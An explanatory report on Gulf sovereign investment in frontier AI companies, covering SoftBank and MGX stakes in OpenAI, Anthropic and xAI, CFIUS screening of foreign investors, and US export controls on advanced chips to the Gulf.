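# Gulf sovereign capital in frontier AI: SoftBank, MGX and the debate over their role

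## Who the Gulf investors are and how their money reaches AI companies

Gulf sovereign capital in frontier AI is money that state-controlled investors from Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia use to buy shares in the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and to fund the data centers where those models run. Much of it comes from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. The Gulf governments want economies that depend less on oil, and AI companies need more cash than venture capital firms can easily supply. Years before ChatGPT existed, Gulf investors also put a large amount into SoftBank, a Japanese technology group that later became one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders.

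Defenders of these investments say they provide patient capital for an expensive industry, while critics say they let foreign governments buy influence over a strategic technology. The United States screens some of the deals for national-security risk. Both sides cite very large figures, which often combine money an investor has paid with money it has only promised, or might promise according to a reporter's source.

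### The investors

The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the kingdom day to day, chairs it. PIF backs Humain, a Saudi AI company that has begun to invest in AI developers abroad.

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), works through several bodies, including Mubadala, one of its sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an AI and cloud company. In 2024 the two launched MGX, a state-controlled firm that invests in AI and related technology. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion.

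Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026) and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is MGX's vice chairman. Senior figures in the Abu Dhabi state therefore decide on MGX's stakes in American AI companies, which is a large part of why the investments attract attention.

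SoftBank is a listed Japanese company whose founder, Masayoshi Son, is its chairman and chief executive. No Gulf state controls it, but Gulf states gave it a great deal of money to invest.

### The Vision Funds

SoftBank's first Vision Fund opened in 2017 with $93 billion (Hancock, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, 2026). PIF committed about $45 billion and Mubadala about $15 billion, together a little under two thirds of the total. The fund bought stakes in young technology companies. Its best-known mistake was WeWork, the office-rental firm that later filed for bankruptcy.

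SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) describes two types of unit that investors in the fund can hold. Preferred units pay a fixed 7% a year on the amount contributed, half in June and half in December, and their holders have priority when the fund returns capital. An investor with $1 billion in preferred units therefore receives $70 million a year regardless of how the portfolio performs, as long as the fund can pay. Holders of equity units receive any remaining gains and bear any remaining losses.

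The effect is much like borrowing. If a $100 fund with $40 of preferred units gains 20%, the preferred holders take $2.80 and the equity holders keep $17.20, a return of almost 29% on their $60. If the fund loses 10%, the preferred holders still take $2.80 and the equity holders lose about 21%. An investor who holds both kinds of unit therefore combines a bond-like investment with a riskier stake in startups.

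By March 2026, little of the preferred layer remained. Outside investors, including PIF and Mubadala, held about $3.7 billion of it, on which a 7% return is about $260 million a year. Their total remaining interest in the fund was worth about $20.3 billion, so the value of most of it now depends on the portfolio's performance.

The Gulf money in the first Vision Fund did not buy OpenAI shares. SoftBank bought those shares through the second Vision Fund, into which no outside investor had put any cash as of March 2026. SoftBank holds 82.75% of the second fund's equity, and a company that Son controls holds the remaining 17.25%. That company has not paid for its share in cash and owes the fund about $3.1 billion, which Son guarantees personally.

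In the year to March 2026, the second fund gained about $43 billion, mostly because OpenAI's valuation rose. The first fund, which PIF and Mubadala had backed, gained about $0.3 billion.

Gulf money could still have reached OpenAI indirectly through SoftBank in two ways. The first is through co-investors. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI (later $41 billion) and passed $11 billion of the deal to co-investors. Its accounts don't name them, so a Gulf fund could be among them. The second is through SoftBank's general pool of cash, since money is fungible. But the known payments went the other way, from SoftBank towards its Gulf partners, during the months when it was raising money for OpenAI. In 2023 SoftBank agreed to buy the first Vision Fund's shares in Arm, the chip designer, for $16.1 billion, and it paid the last installment by August 2025. In the year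 to March 2026 the fund also paid about $4.4 billion to its outside investors.

### How SoftBank paid for OpenAI

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in September 2024 and had invested $34.6 billion by February 2026. Most of that came in two payments under a March 2025 agreement: $7.5 billion in April 2025 and $22.5 billion that December.

The second fund borrowed $8.5 billion from SoftBank itself for the April payment and had repaid the loan by February 2026. In October 2025 SoftBank sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). SoftBank had fixed the terms of the December payment months before, and by the time it paid the $22.5 billion it could book the shares at $34.5 billion. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment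 in OpenAI* (2025) puts its stake in OpenAI at that point at about 11%.

In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), SoftBank Group announced that it would invest another $30 billion in three equal parts, due in April, July and October 2026. That would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. It planned to pay with short-term loans at first and replace them later using existing assets and other financing.

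In March 2026, three Japanese banks (Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG) and two American banks (Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase) agreed to lend SoftBank up to $40 billion, unsecured and repayable within a year. Of this, $30 billion was for investing in OpenAI. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion for the April payment and another $10 billion for the July payment. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records the July borrowing. SoftBank has since announced an early repayment of some of this debt.

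The debt is large even by SoftBank's standards. The group's interest-bearing debt, including that of its Japanese telecoms business, rose from ¥18.0 trillion to ¥24.7 trillion (about $154 billion) in the year to March 2026, before SoftBank drew any of the new loans. As far as its accounts show, SoftBank has funded its OpenAI stake with bank credit and its own assets.

In October 2026 SoftBank was in talks to raise as much as $100 billion from investors in the Gulf. This money was only under discussion, so it should not be added to the figures above. If the talks led to a new fund that bought AI assets, Gulf states would be financing SoftBank's AI purchases in a way that they were not in March 2026.

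### Direct stakes

The simpler path is for a Gulf investor to buy shares in an AI company under its own name, which MGX does more than any other Gulf body. It first invested in OpenAI in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024. At the time, Arabian Business cited reports that OpenAI had asked its investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. MGX now owns shares in both Anthropic and xAI.

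MGX invested in OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

MGX was a "co-lead" of OpenAI's $122 billion round, a label that can mislead readers about the scale of Gulf money, because MGX must have contributed less than a tenth of the total. Most of the round came from three companies. Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). heise online's *Record Funding* attributes the remaining $12 billion to investment firms and wealthy individuals. MGX and four other firms, Andreessen Horowitz, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price, jointly led a venture portion of roughly $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From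 MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). Several other funds also took part, so MGX's share of the round was probably well below a tenth.

OpenAI could have received at most $67 billion of its $122 billion round when it closed that spring. Amazon's commitment included $35 billion that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, and SoftBank still had $20 billion to pay in July and October.

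UAE investors took on a larger role in the autumn. In early October, Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026) that MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might together invest up to $10 billion in a $30 billion round. OpenAI had set its own valuation at $1.4 trillion, and no investor was yet leading. Some investors balked at the price. By late October OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion, and UAE investors were leading the round with the American firm Coatue, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026), which relied on unnamed people who spoke to CNBC and Bloomberg. One of them also said that OpenAI was negotiating for computing capacity from the UAE at the same time. If that is right, the UAE was both an investor and a prospective supplier in the same talks, which matters more for its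 influence than the size of its investment. An $11 billion tranche followed in November at the lower valuation.

| Date | OpenAI round | Valuation | MGX's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | First investment, amount undisclosed | Completed |
| Late 2024 to early 2026 | Various | Various | Four follow-on investments | Completed |
| March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn, including the new money | One of five co-leads of a portion of about $10bn | Closed, with some of the other investors' money conditional or due later |
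| October 2026 | Up to $30bn | $1.4tn, then $1.25tn, before the new money | In talks, with other UAE funds, over as much as $10bn | Reported talks |
| November 2026 | $11bn tranche | $1.25tn | No separate figure | Reported tranche |

The $852 billion valuation in the table includes the $122 billion that investors were putting in (without it, OpenAI was worth $730 billion), while the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money. For an investor who bought in March, the fair comparison is between these two figures, a rise of about 47% in roughly seven months.

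Anthropic is MGX's most profitable publicly traded holding. MGX already had a stake when it co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. It also joined the next round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. An MGX spokesperson put the gain at about $20 billion, based on the closing price on 19 November. MGX has not sold the shares, so the gain will change with their price.

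xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has more Gulf investors. Humain put $3 billion into its $20 billion round in February 2026, and MGX also took part. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX shortly afterwards, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but its share of SpaceX is much smaller. Hancock gives an expected listing value of $1.77 trillion for SpaceX, so a stake still worth $3 billion would be less than 0.2% of the merged company. Qatar's and Oman's sovereign funds had invested in xAI earlier, in December 2024, and Qatar's fund also holds a stake in Anthropic.

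### Stargate

In January 2025, President Trump presented Stargate, an American data-center venture by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, at the White House. The partners said they would invest $500 billion over four years. MEED's *Abu Dhabi's MGX signs up for $500bn Stargate project* (2025) reports that Musk, whom they had left out, replied that they did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Musk was a competitor with a motive to criticize the venture, but the $500 billion was a spending plan, and the partners did not yet have the full amount.

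Press reports put MGX's pledge at about $7 billion, or 1.4% of the headline sum. There appears to be no public figure for how much MGX has paid in, so for now the $7 billion is best treated as a reported pledge, and adding it to MGX's purchases of OpenAI shares would be a mistake.

It would also be a mistake because the two things are different assets. An equity partner in a venture like this ordinarily owns a slice of the venture: a claim on whatever buildings, equipment and contracts it holds, and on the income from supplying computing power, once the lenders have had their share. That brings no claim on OpenAI's profits and no shareholder vote at OpenAI. What it can bring is a commercial relationship with a company that badly needs computing power. (Stargate UAE, the data center that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, is a separate project despite the name.)

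MGX's other infrastructure holdings are firmer. It and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, in a deal worth about $40 billion, and have committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX also runs a $30 billion infrastructure vehicle with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. In deals like these, MGX invests alongside American asset managers and technology companies, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the money is Abu Dhabi's.

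### Whose money MGX invests

The same difficulty now applies to MGX. On 1 July 2026, Nagraj reported in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) that MGX had closed its first fund at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target. The money came from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MGX said in the statement Reddy quotes that the fund had already invested in 14 companies.

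The headline number here also counts commitments. Investors in such a fund promise an amount and pay it in stages as the manager asks for it, which can take a long time. By March 2026, almost nine years after it opened, the first Vision Fund had still not called $8.2 billion of its outside commitments.

In these funds, the party that supplies the money is often not the one that decides where it goes, although the term "sovereign capital" suggests that a state does both. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi supplied most of the money in the first Vision Fund, but SoftBank's managers picked the companies. An Abu Dhabi state firm picks the companies for MGX's first fund, where some of the money belongs to institutions on other continents. If part of the Anthropic stake is held in that fund, then part of the $20 billion gain belongs to those institutions, even though headlines credit all of it to Abu Dhabi.

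Because MGX also invests outside money, its holdings overstate how much wealth the Gulf states are gaining from AI, by an unknown amount. The outside money is less reassuring about influence, because investors in a fund of this kind normally leave decisions to the manager, and the manager's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

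## How the United States screens Gulf investment in AI companies

When a Gulf fund buys into an American AI company, the main check on the deal is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The committee, a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign investments for national security risks. President Ford created it in 1975. For decades it dealt mostly with foreigners taking control of American companies, but in 2018 Congress extended its powers to some smaller stakes, the kind Gulf investors usually hold in AI companies.

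### How a review works

CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, lists the deals that CFIUS can review. The oldest category is any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. CFIUS can also review a smaller stake if it carries certain rights and the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. (A last category covers real estate near military bases and similar sites.)

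Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary, but many investors file because clearance generally protects a deal from later challenge. The committee can examine an unreviewed deal years after it closed and force the investor to sell.

eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* lists two situations in which investors had to file as of August 2026. In one, a single foreign government has a "substantial interest" in the investor, and the investor is acquiring a substantial interest in a business with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. Under the definitions Treasury adopted in 2020, the government must hold at least 49% of the investor, and the investor must be acquiring at least 25% of the votes in the business. PIF meets the first condition because the Saudi state owns it outright. But 25% of OpenAI would cost more than $300 billion at its November valuation, so this rule is unlikely to affect Gulf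 stakes in the largest AI companies.

In the other situation, the parties must file whatever the size of the stake. This applies if the business makes a critical technology that it would need a US export license to send to the investor, and the investor is gaining either control or one of the rights that bring a smaller stake within CFIUS's reach. The parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

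Once the parties submit a full notice, CFIUS has 45 days for a first review. It weighs the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the business, and the consequences for national security if the investor exploits that vulnerability. For a Gulf stake in an AI company, it might ask whether the investor is likely to pass secrets to China, which secrets the investor could see, and what China could do with them. If the committee still has concerns, it gets another 45 days to investigate. It can negotiate conditions, such as limits on what the investor may see, and monitor compliance. If no conditions would resolve its concerns, the committee refers the deal to the president, who can block it or, if it has already closed, order the investor to sell.

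CFIUS cleared 90% of the transactions it reviewed over the past five years, according to CSIS, but the process can be slow. Parties withdrew and refiled about a quarter of the deals in 2024, often to get more time, and some practitioners tell companies to allow five or six months.

### Stakes short of control

The screening of a minority stake depends on the rights that come with the shares. *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes the statute's list of these rights: access to material nonpublic technical information; a seat on the board as a member or observer, or the right to nominate a director; and involvement, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about critical technology or sensitive data.

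"Technical information" here means the know-how needed to design or make a critical technology. FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information* reproduces an official example in which a company tells an investor that it has finished a prototype but gives no technical details. That doesn't count as technical information, and neither do ordinary financial results. An AI company's unpublished training methods would be an obvious candidate if its models are a critical technology.

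If an Abu Dhabi state fund buys 1% of an American AI company and gets only the shares and their votes, the investment is passive and CFIUS has no power to review it. This is true at any price, including the roughly $12.5 billion that 1% of OpenAI would cost.

Now suppose the fund buys the same 1% and may also send an observer to board meetings. An observer can't vote but hears the directors discuss the company's plans. That right alone lets CFIUS review the stake, provided the company has sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. The regulations contain a similar example with a 4% stake. Because 1% is far below the 25% threshold, the fund wouldn't have to file unless the company makes something that it would need a license to export to the UAE. In that case, the fund and the company must file before they complete the deal.

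An outsider usually can't tell which of these two situations applies to a real stake, because funding round announcements tend to give a valuation and a list of investors but omit the rights each investor negotiated.

Gulf governments can also invest through a fund that someone else manages, as they did in the first Vision Fund. For the 49% test, CFIUS counts only the government's share of the general partner, the firm that manages the fund, and ignores money the government supplies as a limited partner, an investor with no part in management. A fund is exempt from compulsory filing if its general partner is not foreign and its foreign limited partners have no control over its decisions. However, a limited partner that gains access to a company's technical secrets must still file for its own indirect stake.

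A Gulf state could therefore put billions of dollars into an American venture fund that buys shares in AI companies, and nobody would have to file. MGX manages its own fund from Abu Dhabi, so it presumably can't use this exemption.

### AI models as a critical technology

The statute does not list AI as a critical technology. Critical technologies are mostly items that already need an export license for certain security reasons, plus any "emerging" technologies that the Commerce Department controls under a 2018 law. The status of AI models has therefore changed more than once in two years as American export policy changed.

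In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the developer of a closed model keeps them secret. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the controls covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, for reasons of "regional stability". Items controlled for those reasons count as critical technologies.

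The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, which no one ever enforced. But Commerce did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). For the roughly 18 months in between, a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were making a critical technology under the rule. MGX bought shares in both companies during that time.

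The argument was stronger for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials had reportedly heard of a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Commerce relied partly on its power over emerging technologies. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before.

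A technology that Commerce controls under that power is automatically a critical technology for CFIUS. While the order was in force, a foreign investor that gained an observer seat at Anthropic would probably have had to file with CFIUS. But the order's legal basis was open to doubt. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had long held that remote access to software is not an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

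Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that exporting the models no longer required a license. With the Diffusion Rule gone too, training AI models alone probably does not make a company a critical technology business. A company may still be one for other reasons. xAI, for instance, is now part of SpaceX, and the United States tightly controls rocket exports.

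CFIUS can often review a stake in an AI company whether or not the company's models count as critical technologies, because a company with a popular chatbot probably holds enough sensitive personal data to qualify for review. A specialist interviewed by MLex (2026) expects CFIUS investigators to be skeptical of foreign access to such data even when AI is not involved. The models' classification mainly affects whether a small investor must file with CFIUS or can choose whether to do so.

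That duty may also have become lighter for UAE investors. The filing rules exempt some critical technologies that an American company could export to the investor under a license exception. One of those exceptions covers a group of favored countries, which the UAE joined in July 2026.

### Gulf investors under review

In 2023 the Biden administration was reviewing more than half a dozen acquisitions, including deals by the sovereign wealth funds PIF, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority. Bloomberg Law's *Mideast Wealth Funds Draw Greater US Scrutiny Over China Ties* (2023) cites unnamed people with direct knowledge of the reviews, who said officials feared that technology sent to the UAE could end up in Beijing. Abu Dhabi worried the officials most because the same few royals decide on national security, foreign policy and investment abroad.

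CFIUS asked to see the internal books of several Gulf funds, and the funds resisted opening their full records to a foreign government. Their resistance is understandable, since the United States would be unlikely to show its own state finances to Abu Dhabi. But it left CFIUS with less evidence about the investors it was assessing. In one contested deal, completed in 2024, Mubadala bought a stake in Fortress, an American investment firm that SoftBank owned.

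In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a Californian chip startup that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The round was much smaller than any of MGX's known AI deals, but a chip designer's main asset is the kind of technical information that CFIUS exists to protect. About six months later, Schwartz notes, Prosperity7 became the only foreign investor in Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup.

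G42 had more success with Cerebras, an American AI chip company that had been building supercomputers for it. CFIUS's review of G42's investment took so long that Reuters reported in October 2024 that Cerebras would probably have to postpone its stock market listing. Cerebras announced on 31 March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* lists the clearance first among ten Trump administration decisions that benefited the UAE despite security concerns. The clearance alone is weak evidence of favoritism, since the review began under President Biden and most CFIUS reviews end in clearance.

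There seems to be no public record of a CFIUS review of MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the lack of a record doesn't show whether it reviewed or approved them. A Treasury spokesperson told Bloomberg in 2023 that it does not comment on transactions it "may or may not be reviewing". A company can announce a clearance, as Cerebras did when it wanted to go public, but doesn't have to. If MGX's stakes are passive, CFIUS had no power to review them.

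### G42's links to China

Much of the concern about UAE money centers on G42, which helped found MGX and has the same chairman. The evidence against G42 varies widely in quality.

G42 has a documented history of business with China. It ran vaccine trials with Sinopharm, a Chinese state company, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI, and used equipment from Huawei. It hired a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com for its $10 billion technology fund, which bought a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American technology could leak to China through such relationships, though they do not show that any did.

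The claim that technology leaked to China rests on intelligence that outsiders can't check. The Senate Democrats cite an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that American spies concluded under President Biden that China had used technology from G42 to improve its missiles. If true, this is much more serious than a stake in ByteDance. They also cite press reports that American intelligence agencies regarded ToTok, a messaging app connected with G42, as a spying tool for the UAE government. That concern would remain even if G42 cut all its ties to China.

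Part of the case against G42 consists of accusations by politicians. In January 2024 the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, citing links to the Chinese military. Senate Democrats say the department considered putting G42 on its trade blacklist. It has since licensed the company to buy advanced American chips.

G42 denied having links to the Chinese government or military. It promised to phase out Huawei equipment, sold its ByteDance shares and said in February 2024 that it had divested from China. Two months later, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

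The Senate Democrats doubt that G42's break with China was complete. They cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund. Such a transfer separates G42 from the Chinese companies, which helps address concerns about what its engineers might share, but it does much less to address concerns about Abu Dhabi's leadership because an Abu Dhabi firm would still manage the holdings.

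### The case for faster approval

The UAE was among the five countries with the most CFIUS filings in 2024. A fund that files repeatedly has to explain its ownership and management each time, and officials spend hours on investors they already know. The committee carried out 116 investigations in 2024, up from 67 in 2015. Reviewing familiar investors faster would give it more time for risky ones. Delay also costs more in AI than in most industries, because valuations can rise steeply within months, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

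In February 2025 President Trump called for a fast track for investors from allied countries. They would have to show "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries, as quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*. Treasury announced the Known Investor Program that May. The UAE had reportedly lobbied for faster approvals. The Senate Democrats link the announcement to Abu Dhabi's dealings with the Trump family's crypto company.

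An investor in the program would disclose its ownership, management, compliance history and strategy in advance, then submit less with each deal. Under Treasury's draft criteria, it would need at least three cleared deals in the past three years and another expected within 12 months. It would also need a clean record with CFIUS for five years and only limited ties to adversary countries. The law firm Pillsbury expects the program to mainly benefit frequent filers from countries CFIUS considers low-risk. Abu Dhabi's funds file often enough, but the 2023 reviews suggest officials did not see them as low-risk then.

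The program would speed up only the part of a review that concerns the investor. Officials would still have to assess each target company, and CFIUS states that neither the program nor its pilot changes the committee's jurisdiction or legal process. The pilot questionnaire is longer than a normal filing. To qualify, Gulf funds that refused to disclose their financial records in 2023 may have to reveal more than they would like. If they agree, CFIUS could learn more about them.

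Treasury has been testing the program since 2025 with a small group of investors whose names are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether MGX or Mubadala is among them. In September 2026, a US official expected the full program to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

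## Chip exports and data centers in the Gulf

Gulf states attract data centers because they can offer AI companies abundant energy and fast construction as well as money, but they don't make the advanced chips that data centers need. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and since 2023 buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have generally needed a US export license to get them. Abu Dhabi therefore depends on the US government both to clear its investments in American AI companies and to license chips for its own data centers, and the two governments have negotiated over both at once.

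### Emirati money for American chips

OpenAI's May 2025 announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, pairs a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi with Emirati investment in Stargate's U.S. sites. The cluster would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. It is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a week before the announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States.

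OpenAI gave no ratio between the two investments, but the White House did. According to *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. The UAE therefore has to support at least one gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, or at least five if the campus is completed.

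This condition is looser than it sounds. A small stake in a data center, or a loan to one, could count as investing or financing. The White House also set no deadline and no minimum share of the cost. MGX's reported pledge to the American Stargate venture presumably counts, but there seems to be no public tally of what the UAE has funded.

American officials also seem to have overstated Emirati investment. When the Commerce Department eased chip controls on the UAE in July 2026, it cited the country's direct investment in the United States, "valued at over $1 trillion". The White House had put that investment at $35 billion in 2023. It is unlikely to have grown almost thirtyfold in under three years, so the larger figure probably includes other assets or part of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has promised to invest over ten years.

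### How the export rules changed

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and model weights, and divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the large middle tier, where the basic limit was about 50,000 chips per country through 2027. Companies that met security standards could get more.

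The rule let American cloud companies build data centers in middle-tier countries, including the Gulf states, under a general authorization. They could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries and had to keep at least half in the United States.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That removed the caps, but the 2023 license requirement still applied to the Gulf. The number of chips each country could buy now depended on negotiations, and Trump was touring the Gulf that week.

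MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cites reports by Reuters and others of a pending deal for up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. According to press reports, G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. Each year, G42's 100,000 chips would have been double the old national limit. But the plan was preliminary, and the White House's public account of the agreement included no chip numbers.

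Six months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). For G42, this was about a third of the reported annual figure. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which Commerce did not publish. Microsoft and Oracle already had approvals for projects in the UAE, but those did not extend to Emirati companies, according to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

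The largest change came after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. The UAE helped, and in July Commerce rewarded it with a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies no longer need a license for advanced AI chips. Neither do G42, its subsidiary Core42, or eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list. Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned companies, still need a license or must ask Commerce to add them to the exempt list. MGX also needs a license, but Commerce intends to review applications involving it "favorably".

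G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The rule doesn't define a US company. If registering in Delaware were enough, G42 could qualify with the same owners and chairman.

Saudi Arabia has received no comparable exemption. Qatar reached its own deal in November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two thirds of them for data centers that American companies operate.

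### What is running so far

The Gulf has far more announced capacity than working capacity.

| Buyer | Announced | US permission | Delivered or operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 1GW Stargate UAE, within a 5GW campus | Up to 35,000 chips (November 2025), then no license needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | No public count of chips; first 200MW still only expected in late October 2026 |
| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 chips (November 2025) | AMD chips serving customers by September 2026; an Nvidia deployment due to start in late 2026 |
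| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Promised by Commerce | None reported |

In January 2026, G42's management expected the first chips for the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE within months, according to the Russian trade press report *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (ServerNews, 2026). There seems to be no public confirmation that they arrived. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the 200 megawatts as expected to operate in 2026.

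Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Humain's cluster of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, is serving customers, and that the partners plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. Humain's Nvidia plans are further behind. On the day Humain received permission for 35,000 chips, it said it would buy 600,000, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). Its latest plan with Nvidia is for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

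Humain's figures work out at about 3 kilowatts per processor, which can be used to roughly estimate the power capacity the 2025 licenses would support. At that rate, 35,000 processors would need about 110 megawatts. A GB300 module holds two processors, so if Commerce was counting modules, the total would be closer to 220 megawatts. Either way, G42's license covered a few percent of the capacity of a 5-gigawatt campus. The July exemption matters much more because it has no limit on quantity.

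### Security risks

The simplest risk is that someone ships the chips on to China. In November 2026 a rack of GB300 chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it was a sample shipped to Malaysia under license in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got to China. Commerce relies on reporting requirements and an export control officer posted to the UAE to prevent such cases in the Gulf. Inspectors can count the racks in a few huge data centers more easily than they can follow chips through a chain of resellers, so the Gulf projects probably carry less of this risk than most exports. But counting only helps if inspectors can get in often enough to notice missing racks.

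A Chinese company that can rent chips over the internet doesn't need to smuggle them. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics fear G42's computing power could end up being rented to Beijing. American policy already covers some Chinese data centers overseas. According to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, a company headquartered in China needs a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world.

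The main safeguard for rented computing is a "know your customer" check, in which the data center's operator verifies who is renting. The Commerce Department made these checks part of the Qatar deal and says its earlier deals in the region have similar requirements. A Chinese lab could still rent through a company registered outside China, and the safeguard would then depend on the operator noticing. Microsoft has a strong reason to look closely, since it would face penalties in the United States. Outsiders have less reason to trust G42's checks, given its past business with China.

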